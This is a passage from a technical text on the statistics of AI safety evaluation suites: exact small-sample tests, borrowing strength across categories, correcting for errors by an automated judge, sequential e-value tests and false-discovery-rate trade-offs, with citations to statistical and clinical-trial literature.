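A wrong prior makes the interval wider here. Cortinovis and Caron (2024), in *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions*, prove that with a normal prior the interval widens without limit as the data move away from the prior. With a Laplace prior, which gives more weight to large effects, the width stays bounded. The horseshoe prior has still heavier tails, and its interval approaches the ordinary one as the data become extreme. They compared all three on a breast cancer dataset with 2,541 regression coefficients. The normal and Laplace priors gave shorter intervals than the ordinary method for about 93% of the coefficients, and the horseshoe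 for about 90%. For one coefficient that fit the priors poorly, the normal prior's interval was 48 times as wide as the ordinary one, the Laplace prior's was 1.5 times as wide, and the horseshoe's was about the same.

For a safety suite, this protection seems worth a slightly smaller gain in typical categories, since an evaluator most needs to notice the category that differs from the rest. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) uses the horseshoe in this way to combine a few labelled cases with many machine predictions. The prior assumes that the predictions are usually accurate, and the interval returns to the standard one when they are not.

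### Exact tests for small counts

The FAB formula requires z to be close to normal, but failure counts in small categories rarely are. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested normal-theory intervals on simulated benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

Calculating the standard error from the reference rate, as in the Korean example, avoids a standard error of zero when there are no failures, but it doesn't make the counts normally distributed. At a failure rate of 10%, the normal approximation puts the probability of z = 1.8 or more at 3.6%, while the exact binomial probability of six or more failures in 30 trials is 7.3%. The apparent increase is therefore not significant at the 5% level, even with a one-sided test.

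Bartels, Mielke and Glimm (2019), in *Confidence intervals with maximal average power*, construct a test that uses exact binomial probabilities. For each possible count x, the evaluator calculates

(beta-binomial probability of x under the prior) / (binomial probability of x at the reference rate)

A high ratio means the count is more probable under the prior than at the reference rate. The evaluator adds counts to a set, lowest ratio first, until the set has a probability of at least 95% at the reference rate. A count outside the set is evidence of a difference. This test has the highest average power under the prior, apart from small losses because counts are whole numbers, and its error rate never exceeds 5%.

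The table shows this method applied to a category with 30 trials and a reference rate of 10%. For comparison, the top row shows a test that uses no prior and has an error rate of at most 2.5% in each direction.

| Prior for the category | Failures that count as a difference | Type I error rate | Power if the true rate is 2% | Power if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 or more | 0.8% | under 0.001% | 72% |
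| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 7 or more | 2.6% | under 0.001% | 84% |
| Other categories average 14% | 7 or more | 2.6% | under 0.001% | 84% |
| Other categories average 1% | 0, or 18 or more | 4.2% | 55% | 0.06% |
| The same, with 10% of the weight uniform | 0, or 9 or more | 4.4% | 55% | 57% |

The prior with a mean of 14% has the same spread as the prior in the Korean example, but it gives the same test as a uniform prior. Rejecting at six failures would raise the error rate to 7.3%, so the other categories' increases don't help. Because failures are counted in whole numbers, a prior often has to be strong before it changes the test.

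When it does change the test, the effect can be large. The leave-one-out prior from the running example, Beta(0.5, 49.5), has a mean of 1% and lets the test detect that a category is safer than the reference. With 30 trials, neither the uniform prior nor the test without a prior can do this. But at a failure rate of 2%, the test has 55% power, the same as the zero-failure rule, so the prior doesn't make the safety claim any easier to support.

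This prior also leaves the test with almost no power to detect increases. Seventeen failures in 30 trials would not count as a difference from 10%, although a category with a 10% failure rate would produce that many less than once in a billion evaluations. Giving a tenth of the prior's weight to a uniform distribution solves most of this problem. The test then detects a rise to 30% more than half the time, without losing power when the true rate is 2%. Cortinovis and Caron prove their results on heavy-tailed priors only for normal data, but this example suggests that the same precaution is worth taking with counts.

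Bartels and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 100 trials and a prior concentrated around 50%. When the true rate is 55%, this prior gives 62% power to reject a rate of 45%, compared with 46% for a vague prior. The concentrated prior also has higher average power when the true rates are drawn from it, at 18.5% against 15.4%. When the rates are spread over the whole range, its average power is lower than the vague prior's, at 66.4% against 79.8%. Bartels and colleagues also note that the method has no established way to handle additional unknown quantities, such as correlation between trials.

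### Has a category changed since the last release?

So far the reference rate has been known, but an evaluator usually has only a small sample from the old release as well. It is then best to run both releases on the same prompts. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) does this to check whether compressing a language model has reduced its accuracy. Only the questions on which the two versions' scores differ give information about a change. If accuracy is the same, each of these "flips" is equally likely to go either way, so the number of flips from right to wrong follows a binomial distribution with probability one half.

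Flips alone don't show that anything has changed. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of its scores flipped, probably because of small numerical errors. Their test looks for an imbalance between flips from right to wrong and flips from wrong to right. Across 25,282 questions, it detected a drop in accuracy of 0.79 percentage points (p = 0.00002).

A category with 30 prompts has far fewer flips. A one-sided test for an increase in the failure rate requires at least five flips, all from safe to unsafe, to give a significant result. Five such flips would raise the failure rate by 17 percentage points. An ordinary two-sided test requires six flips in the same direction.

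The exact method of Bartels and colleagues works here too, with one half as the reference rate and a prior from the flips in the other categories. With eight flips in the category, the ordinary two-sided test reports a change only if all eight go the same way. If the prior leans slightly towards a rise in failures, the test also reports a change when seven of the eight are from safe to unsafe. It can still detect a change when all eight go the other way, and its error rate is 3.9%. With only five flips, even a slight lean makes the test one-sided, so it reports a change if all five are from safe to unsafe but never if all five are from unsafe to safe.

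Kübler and colleagues chose a one-sided test because they only wanted to know whether a model had got worse. An evaluator with the same question should also use a one-sided test, and the other categories' flips won't sharpen it.

If the two releases answered different prompts, their results can't be paired, and both failure rates are unknown. The power of a one-sided test then depends on the old rate as well as the change, so the evaluator has to choose where to have the most power. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) constructs a one-sided test for this case that controls the error rate exactly and has the highest average power. The average depends on how the evaluator weights the possible pairs of rates, and data from the other categories could help set those weights.

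## What can be borrowed besides the failure rate?

Results from other categories can make a one-sided safety test more powerful if they help estimate something other than the failure rate being tested. The proof against borrowing assumes that each category is described by a single unknown number. Many evaluations have other unknowns, such as how much graded scores vary or how often an automated judge misses a failure. A test that ignores the other categories has to allow for more uncertainty about these unknowns, which reduces its power. But borrowing can raise the false-pass rate if the categories differ in these respects. Using other categories' results to plan how many trials to run doesn't carry that risk.

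### Noise in graded scores

Some tests grade each response on a scale, such as harmfulness from 0 to 10. A safety claim then states that the category's mean score is below a threshold. The usual test divides the distance between the threshold and the observed mean by the estimated standard error:

t = (threshold − observed mean) / (s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the category's own scores. With few trials, s is sometimes much too small by chance, which makes t too large. Student's t-distribution corrects for this by setting a higher critical value, the value that t must exceed. The critical value depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information there is about the variance. Five trials give 4 degrees of freedom and a one-sided 5% critical value of 2.13. The critical value falls to 1.76 with 14 degrees of freedom and to 1.64 with a known variance. If the true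 mean is 2.5 standard errors below the threshold, the category passes 66% of the time with 4 degrees of freedom, 77% with 14 and 80% with a known variance.

The moderated t-test, which geneticists use widely through a program called limma, gets the extra degrees of freedom from other units, such as genes. It replaces s² with

(ν₀s₀² + νs²) / (ν₀ + ν)

where ν is the category's own degrees of freedom, s₀² is a typical variance across all units, and ν₀ is larger the more closely the units' variances cluster around it. The method estimates s₀² and ν₀ from the data. If the scores are normally distributed and the variances follow the distribution that the model assumes (a scaled inverse chi-squared), the new statistic has ν₀ + ν degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ν₀ = 10, that makes 14. The other categories' mean scores play no part, so it doesn't matter if they are much safer than this one.

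With thirty trials, borrowing information about the variance helps little. In the same example, the test has 29 degrees of freedom and 79% power, and knowing the variance exactly would add less than two percentage points of power. For independent pass-or-fail outcomes, borrowing this information doesn't help, because the failure rate θ determines the variance, θ(1 − θ).

The gain is larger when trials come in clusters. Suppose the thirty prompts are three templates with ten paraphrases each. A cautious evaluator would treat the three template averages as the data, which gives 2 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.92. If the template averages have the same variance in all twelve categories, pooling gives 24 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 1.71. This again requires the averages to be roughly normal, which may be true for graded scores but is not for rare failures.

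The moderated test's 5% error rate is only an average over the categories. In the five-trial example, a category whose true standard deviation is twice s₀ has a false-pass rate of about 13%. Under the model, only about one category in a hundred has a variance that large, but the evaluator wouldn't know which one.

Ignatiadis and Roquain (2026), in *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance*, keep the moderated statistic but do without the model of the variances. Their tests ask whether a unit's mean is zero. If it is, and the noise is symmetric, then flipping the signs of some measurements doesn't change their distribution. The method

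1. estimates ν₀ and s₀² from the sizes of the measurements, ignoring their signs;
2. calculates the moderated statistic for every unit, and again for every sign-flipped version of every unit's data;
3. takes as a unit's p-value the share of all these sign-flipped statistics, pooled over the units, that are at least as large as its own.

A second version uses rotations of the data instead of sign flips. It needs a stronger assumption about the noise, which independent normal errors with equal variance satisfy.

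The guarantee limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are wrong. If the units are independent and the noise has the assumed symmetry, this rate is at most 1.93 times the nominal level, or at most the nominal level with a modified p-value. In data on 439,918 sites in human DNA, measured in ten samples, ordinary t-tests found four differences between two types of immune cell, and the rotation version found 3,033. In a study of 286 protein forms from six donors, t-tests found none and the rotation version found one. In simulations with uniformly distributed noise, which lacks the symmetry the rotation version assumes, that version's false discovery rate rose to about 16% at a nominal 10%, while the sign-flip version's stayed below 10%.

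These tests are two-sided and designed for thousands of units, so they don't carry over directly to twelve safety categories. Ignatiadis and Roquain also show that if each unit needs a p-value that is valid by itself, the method has to compare each unit only with flipped or rotated versions of its own data, and the gain from borrowing disappears. With rotations, the result is exactly the ordinary t-test.

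### Errors of an automated judge

Suppose a judge model flags a share d of the real failures and a share f of the safe responses. If the category's failure rate is θ, then

share flagged = f + (d − f)θ

An evaluator who knows d and f can solve for the failure rate:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

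False alarms make it harder for safe categories to pass. With d = 90% and f = 5%, a category at the 10% threshold has 13.5% of its responses flagged, and one that never fails still has 5% flagged. With 30 trials, the evaluator can't allow any flags, because allowing one would give a false-pass rate of 7.3%. A category with a 2% failure rate therefore passes 12% of the time, compared with 55% under perfect grading.

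People can quickly recheck the few responses the judge flags and remove the false alarms, but they won't find the failures it missed unless they read all the other responses. If the judge misses 10% of failures, the zero-failure rule's false-pass rate rises from 4.2% to 5.9%, and the evaluator needs 32 trials instead of 29 to keep it under 5%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate d and f from a calibration sample that people have labelled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the uncertainty of these estimates into a one-sided safety test. The category passes if the share flagged is below

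p₀ − 1.64 · √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + θ₀² · d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − θ₀)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ ]

Here p₀ is the share that the judge would flag at the threshold θ₀, n is the number of responses that only the judge has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real failures and safe responses in the calibration sample. Feng and colleagues prove that, when the judge has graded many responses, knowing d and f exactly always gives more power than estimating them. Their method controls the false-pass rate only approximately, and they warn that this control may be poor when the calibration sample is very small or failures are rare.

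Pooling the calibration samples brings the test closer to that ideal. Suppose responses are easy to generate, so the judge grades 1,000 in each category, and people label 10 failures and 30 safe responses per category. A category with a 2% failure rate passes about 55% of the time if it uses only its own 40 labels, and more than 99% of the time if all twelve categories share their 480 labels. Without pooling, that precision would take 480 labels in every category, or 5,760 in total.

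This gain is real, but it depends on d and f being the same in every category. Lee and colleagues show that calibration data from one setting remain valid in another if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is truly a failure. Otherwise, for a category where the judge's rates are d′ and f′, the estimated failure rate is off by

[θ(d′ − d) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f)] / (d − f)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for evaluators who calibrate a judge on one model and reuse the result for another. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures in most languages but only 50% in Korean. If Korean's true failure rate is exactly at the 10% threshold, the estimate is 5.3%, and Korean passes about 86% of the time with the pooled labels. With 30 trials and human checks of every flag, the problem is smaller but still serious, because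 the zero-failure rule passes Korean 21% of the time.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes in one category can also bias the verdict. If the false-alarm rate is 1% in Korean and 5% elsewhere, correcting the Korean results with the 5% rate subtracts false alarms that never happened, and a true failure rate of 10% is estimated as 5.8%.

Judges do differ this much between subjects. When Fiedler had Mistral Large assess another model's reasoning on exam questions, it recognised 80% of the wrong answers in engineering but only 34% in law. Reusing a calibration sample between models caused large errors in biology, where one model's true accuracy was 77% but the estimate based on the other model's labels was 24%. In mathematics, the judge's overall quality did not differ significantly between the two models, but reusing the sample still gave one of them a significant 8.9-point lead when the other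 was 0.3 points ahead. As with failure rates, the lack of a significant difference doesn't justify pooling.

Good agreement between judge and humans over the whole suite doesn't justify it either. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics, graded by a panel of six judge models. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel and the human raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally considered substantial agreement. The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel mainly overrated one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and slightly underrated another.

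Arawjo's software, evalstats, avoids the problem by calibrating within each category. It uses prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method averages the judge's scores over all responses, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores in a random labelled sample. With this correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). In 300 repetitions with new random samples, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

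Calibrating within categories saves less labour. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores, and people label m of N responses, the labels are worth about

m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

human labels. In the essay example, 30 labels per topic were worth 47. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per category and sets a minimum of 15. In the running example, 30 labels would mean that people grade every trial, and the judge would save nothing.

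An evaluator who can't calibrate the judge in every category could instead plan for the lowest plausible detection rate. If people check every flag and the judge catches at least 70% of failures in every category, 42 trials without a confirmed failure are enough to keep the false-pass rate below 5%. This still relies on an assumption about all the categories, but a much weaker one than equal error rates.

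### A sequential test with a guessed failure rate

In a fixed test, evaluators have to choose the number of trials in advance, and the best number depends on how safe the category is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that evaluators of language models may not know enough to plan this way. Results from other categories can provide a reasonable guess.

An evaluator can't simply add trials after a disappointing result, because the second chance to pass raises the false-pass rate. A test that allows no failures in 30 trials keeps that rate under 5%, as does a test that allows at most one failure in 46. But if an evaluator runs the 30-trial test first, then gives any category with exactly one failure 16 more trials and passes it if it has no others, the overall false-pass rate is 6.9%.

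A sequential test lets the evaluator check the result after every trial. Before the category's trials begin, the evaluator chooses a guess q for the failure rate, below the threshold θ₀. The evaluator starts a score M at 1, then multiplies it by q/θ₀ after each failure and by (1 − q)/(1 − θ₀) after each safe trial. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that outcome if the failure rate is q divided by its probability if the rate is θ₀. The category passes as soon as M reaches 20.

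The false-pass rate is at most 5%, however bad the guess. If the true failure rate is θ, the average factor for the next trial is

θ · q/θ₀ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q)/(1 − θ₀)

At θ = θ₀, this average factor is q + (1 − q) = 1. Failures lower M and safe trials raise it, so a higher failure rate makes the average factor smaller. The average factor is therefore at most 1 for any unsafe category, and M does not grow on average. If the evaluator stops when the category passes or the budget runs out, the average of M at that point is still at most 1. M is never negative and is at least 20 whenever the category passes, so its average is at least 20 times the probability of passing. An unsafe category therefore passes with probability at most 1/20.

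The final step is a case of Ville's inequality, and *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses the same argument to limit false certifications of language models. Statisticians call a score like M an e-process, and its value at any stopping point an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the evaluator starts with a stake of one unit, bets that the category is safe, and passes the category if the stake grows to 20 units.

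The table shows how many trials the test needs with a 10% threshold. The bottom row gives the smallest fixed test that allows each number of failures.

| Guessed failure rate q | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 | 70 | 84 |
| 2% | 36 | 56 | 75 |
| 1% | 32 | 57 | 82 |
| 0% | 29 | never passes | never passes |
| Fixed test | 29 | 46 | 61 |

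The test needs fewer trials with a good guess than with a poor one. If the true failure rate is 1%, the test takes about 42 trials on average when the guess q is 1% and about 64 when q is 5%. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Abraham Wald with proving in 1945 that a test based on likelihood ratios is the best sequential test between two specified hypotheses.

No guess can bring the number of trials needed below 29, however, because no test with a 5% limit can pass every failure-free category sooner. The sequential test reaches 29 only with q = 0, and then a single failure rules out a pass. A quarter of categories with a 1% failure rate would be ruled out this way. With q = 1%, M reaches only 17.4 after 30 trials without a failure. In the running example, the sequential test can therefore pass a category only if q is at most about 0.5%, in which case it gives the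 same verdicts as the zero-failure rule.

An overly optimistic guess reduces the test's power. If the category's true failure rate is 5%, a guess of 5% leads to a pass after about 180 trials on average. With a guess of 1%, M tends to shrink, so the category will probably never pass.

The evaluator can hedge by averaging M over many guesses, weighted by a prior. The average keeps the 5% guarantee if every guess is below the threshold. With the leave-one-out prior Beta(0.5, 49.5), cut off at 10%, a category passes after 31 trials with no failures or 63 with one. The guarantee also holds if the evaluator changes q before each trial based on everything seen so far, including results from other categories.

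The test assumes that every trial in an unsafe category has at least a 10% chance of failing, whatever the earlier trials showed. If many prompts are variants of one template, several safe responses in a row make another safe response more likely, even in an unsafe category. The average factor can then exceed 1, and the guarantee fails. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that methods with weaker assumptions about independence need more data, and that the stopping point can vary between runs.

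### Dividing a budget of trials

Earlier results can also help an evaluator divide a fixed budget among categories. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluations cheaper, describes the main advantage of sequential methods as directing effort where it can still change the result. The same idea applies when the evaluator fixes all sample sizes in advance.

Suppose the running example's 360 trials are for a new release, and the previous release had failure rates of about 0.5% in four categories, 2% in another four and 8% in the last four. If the rates haven't changed, giving each category 30 trials would produce 6.0 passes on average. The evaluator could instead give 29 trials to each 0.5% category, 61 to each 2% category and none to the 8% categories. The same 360 trials would then produce 7.0 passes on average, because the 61-trial test allows two failures, which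 raises the chance of passing at 2% from 55% to 88%.

The four categories with an 8% failure rate get no trials, so they can't pass. Each would have had only an 8% chance of passing with 30 trials, and the developer may do better to improve the safeguards for those categories first. If the new release has already made them safe, the evaluator misses that improvement. But no unsafe category becomes more likely to pass, because each test counts only new trials and keeps its false-pass rate under 5% regardless of the old results.

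This protection covers only the number of trials in each category. If the evaluator also uses early results to choose which prompts to run within a category, those prompts may no longer represent the category, and the test may measure a different failure rate. *Knowing When to Stop* likewise warns that adaptive selection of test items may undermine a stopping rule.

Human labels for calibrating a judge can be divided between failures and safe responses in a similar way. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then add more of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most. For a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, a test at the 10% threshold calls for six or seven labelled safe responses per labelled failure. If people check every flag, false alarms no longer matter, so all the calibration labels should go to known failures.

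## What can be claimed if errors are controlled across categories instead of in each one?

Under the strict limit, an unsafe category may pass at most 5% of the time, whatever the other categories are like. An evaluator could choose a looser limit for the whole suite, for example that at most 5% of all passes should be wrong. Results from the other categories can then let many more safe categories pass. But a pass supports a weaker claim, because the guarantee applies to the list of passes as a whole, not to any single category such as Korean or fraud.

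### A suite with 100 categories

Suppose a suite has 100 categories with 30 trials each. Ninety have a failure rate of 1%, and the other ten are unsafe, with a failure rate exactly at the 10% threshold. The table shows the average number of categories of each kind with a given number of failures.

| Failures in 30 trials | Safe categories | Unsafe categories | Share unsafe at this count | Share of passes that are wrong if the rule allows this many |
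|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6 | 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20.2 | 1.4 | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 44% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 89% | 6.7% |

The zero-failure rule passes 74% of the safe categories. If the evaluator allows up to two failures, 99.7% of them pass, and wrong passes make up only about 4.4% of all passes. But each unsafe category passes 41% of the time instead of 4.2%, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes rises from 35% to 99.5%.

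This change benefits the developer and people who want to use the 23 additional safe categories that now pass. The extra risk falls on users of the ten unsafe categories. Correct verdicts in the other 99 categories do not protect someone who uses the system only in Korean. If Korean is unsafe, the chance that the evaluation stops it has fallen from 96% to 59%. Taken alone, two failures in 30 trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 20%.

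### The false discovery rate

Let R be the number of categories that pass and V the number of those that are unsafe. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, which counts as zero when nothing passes. An evaluator who limits this rate to 5% can claim that, over many such evaluations, the share of passing categories that are unsafe averages at most 5%.

This rate depends on the mix of categories as well as on the test. If half of the 100 categories were unsafe, 29% of the passes would be wrong under a rule that allows two failures, and slightly more than 5% would be wrong even under the zero-failure rule. If only five were unsafe, the evaluator could pass all 100 without running any trials and meet the limit. A developer could exploit this by adding 100 trivially safe categories to the original suite. The ten unsafe categories would then make up 5% of the suite, so passing every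 category would meet the limit.

An evaluator doesn't know the mix in advance, but the standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, doesn't require knowing it. Each category's p-value is the probability that a category at the threshold would show at most as many failures as this one did. With m categories, the evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 5% × k/m, and passes the k categories with the smallest p-values. In the example, about 67 categories have no failures and a p-value of 4.2%, but the limit for k = 67 is 3.4%, so nothing passes. Because k/m is never more than 1, the procedure can't pass any category that would not pass a separate 5% test.

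All the extra power therefore comes from estimating how many categories are unsafe. John Storey's version of the procedure divides the limit by the estimated unsafe share. If the evaluator knew this share was 10%, the limit for 94 passes would be 47%. That is high enough to admit categories with two failures, whose p-value is 41%.

In practice, the evaluator has to infer the share of unsafe categories from the results. About half of the categories at the threshold should have p-values above 50%, which here means three or more failures. The evaluator can therefore make a cautious estimate of the number of unsafe categories by counting those with three or more failures, adding one, and doubling the result. If six categories had three or more failures, the estimate would be 14, and the procedure would allow one failure but not two. It would allow two failures in only about 15% of evaluations.

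Twelve categories are too few for a good estimate of the mix, and the false discovery rate also means little in such a small suite. If eleven categories have a failure rate of 1% and the twelfth is at the threshold, allowing two failures in each category gives a false discovery rate of 3.4%. The rate is low mainly because one wrong pass is only 8.3% of a list of twelve passes.

### The probability that this category is unsafe

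The statistician Bradley Efron's two-groups model gives a more specific answer. It treats each category as a random draw from one of two groups, unsafe with probability π₀ and safe with probability 1 − π₀. If f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities of x failures in the two groups, the local false discovery rate is

π₀f₀(x) / [π₀f₀(x) + (1 − π₀)f₁(x)]

This is the probability that a category with exactly x failures is unsafe, shown in the fourth column of the table. The ordinary false discovery rate averages these probabilities over all the passes. In the example, that average is 4.4%, but a category that passed with two failures has a 44% probability of being unsafe. The 67 categories with no failures keep the average low.

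A 5% limit on the local rate would allow no failures, the same as the separate test. A limit of 20%, which Efron often uses, would allow one failure. The evaluator could then claim that a category with one failure has a 6.5% probability of being unsafe, if the model is right and nothing else distinguishes this category from the rest.

Both conditions are harder to meet in safety testing than in genetics, where the method is popular. A geneticist may have thousands of genes, and the null hypothesis that a gene has no effect implies a known distribution of results. In safety testing, "unsafe" covers every failure rate from 10% upwards, so the evaluator has to estimate f₀ too, usually from a few bad categories. If many true rates lie between 5% and 15%, thirty trials per category aren't enough to separate the safe categories from the unsafe ones.

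### Averages over a prior

A third option is to average the false-pass rate over a prior for the failure rates of unsafe categories. Suppose a fifth of unsafe categories have a failure rate of 10% and the rest have one of 20%. A rule that allows one failure passes the first kind 18% of the time and the second kind 1.1% of the time, an average of 4.5%. The rule meets a 5% limit on the average, although a category at the 10% threshold passes at more than three times that limit. The evaluator can therefore make a claim only about a typical unsafe category, and only if they know how failure rates are distributed among unsafe categories.

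This average false-pass rate is still conditional on the category being unsafe, whereas the false discovery rate is conditional on a pass. In the suite with 100 categories, the rule that allows two failures has an average false-pass rate of 41% and a false discovery rate of 4.4%. Much of the dispute over Bayesian trials is about which of these two kinds of error matters. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* contrasts the chance of a positive result when there is no effect with the chance that there is no effect when the result is positive, and argues for the second. Viele's *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* likewise argues that borrowing data for a control group can be the better choice if the goal is fewer false positive conclusions. For someone reading a list of passes, the natural measure is the probability that a passed category is unsafe, but calculating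 it requires an assumption about how common unsafe categories are.

Confidence intervals can also have a guarantee that applies to the suite as a whole. In *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2022) construct intervals around shrunken estimates that contain the true value at least 95% of the time on average across categories. Shrinkage biases each estimate by an unknown amount, but the average squared bias follows from the degree of shrinkage. It equals 1/w − 1, where w is the weight on a category's own result and bias is measured in standard errors of the shrunken estimate. They make the intervals wide enough to maintain 95% average coverage under the worst set of biases with that average square.

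For normally distributed results and the 37.5% weight in the running example, the robust interval is about 17% narrower than an ordinary one. An interval that also assumes normally distributed true values would be 39% narrower, but its average coverage can fall well below 95% if that assumption is wrong. The robust interval avoids the assumption but needs enough categories to estimate the spread of their true values.

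Intervals can have 95% coverage on average even if a few categories have very poor coverage. If eleven of twelve intervals always contained the true value, the twelfth would need to contain it only 40% of the time. In a suite of 100, five intervals could miss every time. The category that differs most from the others is the most likely to have poor coverage, because shrinkage biases its estimate the most.

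### Dividing a family-wide error limit

An evaluator may instead want to limit the probability of making any wrong pass, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. With a 5% limit, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that every category on the list of passes is safe. The simplest method gives each category its own test level and makes the levels add up to at most 5%. This works because the chance of at least one wrong pass can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If twelve categories share the limit equally, each gets 0.42%. To pass at that level, a category needs at least 53 trials with no failures, so none could pass with 30 trials each.

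The shares don't have to be equal, and the evaluator may use other data to decide which categories get more. Suppose each of the twelve categories has 60 trials. Requiring zero failures everywhere uses 2.2% of the 5%. The rest is enough to allow one failure in two of the categories, which uses another 1.2 percentage points for each. The evaluator should choose categories where allowing a failure is likely to change the result. Allowing one failure raises the chance of passing from 30% to 66% for a category with a 2% failure rate, but only from 94% to 99.8% for one with a 0.1% failure rate.

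The previous release's results can guide this choice. If they are misleading, the evaluator wastes part of the budget, but the 5% limit still holds because the shares don't depend on the new trials. Current results can also set the shares, as long as each category's share depends only on independent results from the other categories and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

Weighted budgets thus benefit from borrowed information without adding false passes. But they don't beat separate tests. With 60 trials per category, a separate 5% test would allow one failure in each of the twelve categories. The weights only make better use of an error limit that is already stricter.

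The claim that every category in the suite is safe doesn't require a shared error budget. The evaluator makes this claim only if all twelve categories pass their own 5% tests. If any category is unsafe, it fails its test at least 95% of the time, so the evaluator makes the false claim at most 5% of the time. The evaluator can't loosen one test to offset stricter tests in the other eleven, because the looser test may cover the only unsafe category.

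Such a claim is hard to support with small samples. If all twelve categories had a failure rate of 1%, they would all pass the zero-failure rule in only 2.7% of evaluations. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, they would all pass in only 70%.

### How much inflation to accept

An evaluator can compromise between a strict limit and no limit by letting borrowing raise the false-pass rate up to a cap. *Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for trials that compare a treatment with a control group and borrow control results from earlier trials. With full borrowing, the error rate can approach 100% if the earlier control patients differ enough from the current ones.

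Their method starts from the fact that full borrowing always gives the same verdict as an ordinary test at some level. That level, κ, changes with the current control group's result. Calderazzo and colleagues keep it between two limits fixed in advance:

level used = max(min(κ, upper limit), lower limit)

The error rate then can't exceed the upper limit, however misleading the earlier data are. The lower limit prevents borrowing from making the test so strict that it loses most of its power. The upper limit has to be above the ordinary level, because otherwise the test would never be less strict than the ordinary one and would have less power. A second version gradually returns to the ordinary test as the difference between the earlier and current control results grows.

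In their simulations, Calderazzo and colleagues used an ordinary level of 2.5% and limits of 1% and 7.5%. They compared their method with two other ways of borrowing, an empirical Bayes method and a mixture of an informative and a vague prior. When all three had the same maximum error rate, their method lost the least power relative to the best test. They also averaged the results over the prior from the earlier data. If that prior was right, full borrowing had the same average error rate as the ordinary test, 2.5%, and more power.

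That last gain doesn't carry over to a single safety category, because there is no control response to estimate. Borrowing only changes the significance level of the separate test. In the running example, limiting the chance of passing a category at the threshold to 20% would reduce the failures the Bayesian rule permits from three to one. A category with a failure rate of 2% would then pass 88% of the time, and one at the threshold would pass 18% of the time. This is no better than a separate test that allows one failure, but the evaluator has stated the worst case in advance.

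Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to how Calderazzo and colleagues calculate error rates. The calculation fixes both the true control response and the earlier data, and lets only the current data vary. But if the earlier and current patients have the same true response, as the borrowing model assumes, the earlier data would also vary around it. In one simulated design, the two control averages should rarely differ by more than 0.77, so a scenario with a much larger gap contradicts the model. Friede and Röver illustrate the problem by fixing all the data in an ordinary test. Its "error rate" is then either zero or one, which does not indicate how good the test is.

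They also argue that a Bayesian analysis is only meant to be well calibrated on average over its prior. An analyst who doubts that the two sources agree should change the model, for example by giving the earlier data a separate true response and adding a parameter for how much the two responses may differ. They point out that an analyst who doubted that two groups had equal variances would likewise use a model with two variances rather than change the significance level.

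The first objection doesn't remove the problem for a safety suite. Even if an evaluator lets the results of all twelve categories vary and gives each its own true failure rate, borrowing can't raise power at a fixed false-pass rate. The remaining disagreement is whether to judge a test by how it performs on an unsafe category among safe ones, or by its average performance over a prior in which such categories are rare. Changing the model is good advice for estimation, but hierarchical models already allow categories to differ, and in simulations they still pass the unsafe category too often because small samples don't reveal that it is different.

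Calderazzo and colleagues accept that a Bayesian who fully trusts the prior needn't worry about the maximum error rate. They present capping that rate as protection for anyone who doesn't fully trust their prior, since errors in unlikely situations matter more if the prior is wrong. In practice, an evaluator can combine the two approaches by building a more cautious model and then capping its error rate.

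### What drug regulators allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved towards accepting error control on average. In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a non-binding draft from January 2026, the agency says that its usual one-sided error limit of 2.5% may not be appropriate for trials that borrow information. A company can instead propose to declare success when the posterior probability of a benefit is high enough, or when the expected loss from a wrong decision is low enough. The FDA suggests calibrating success criteria to the type I error rate mainly for trials that use Bayesian methods for other purposes, such as complex adaptive designs, or that have little prior information.

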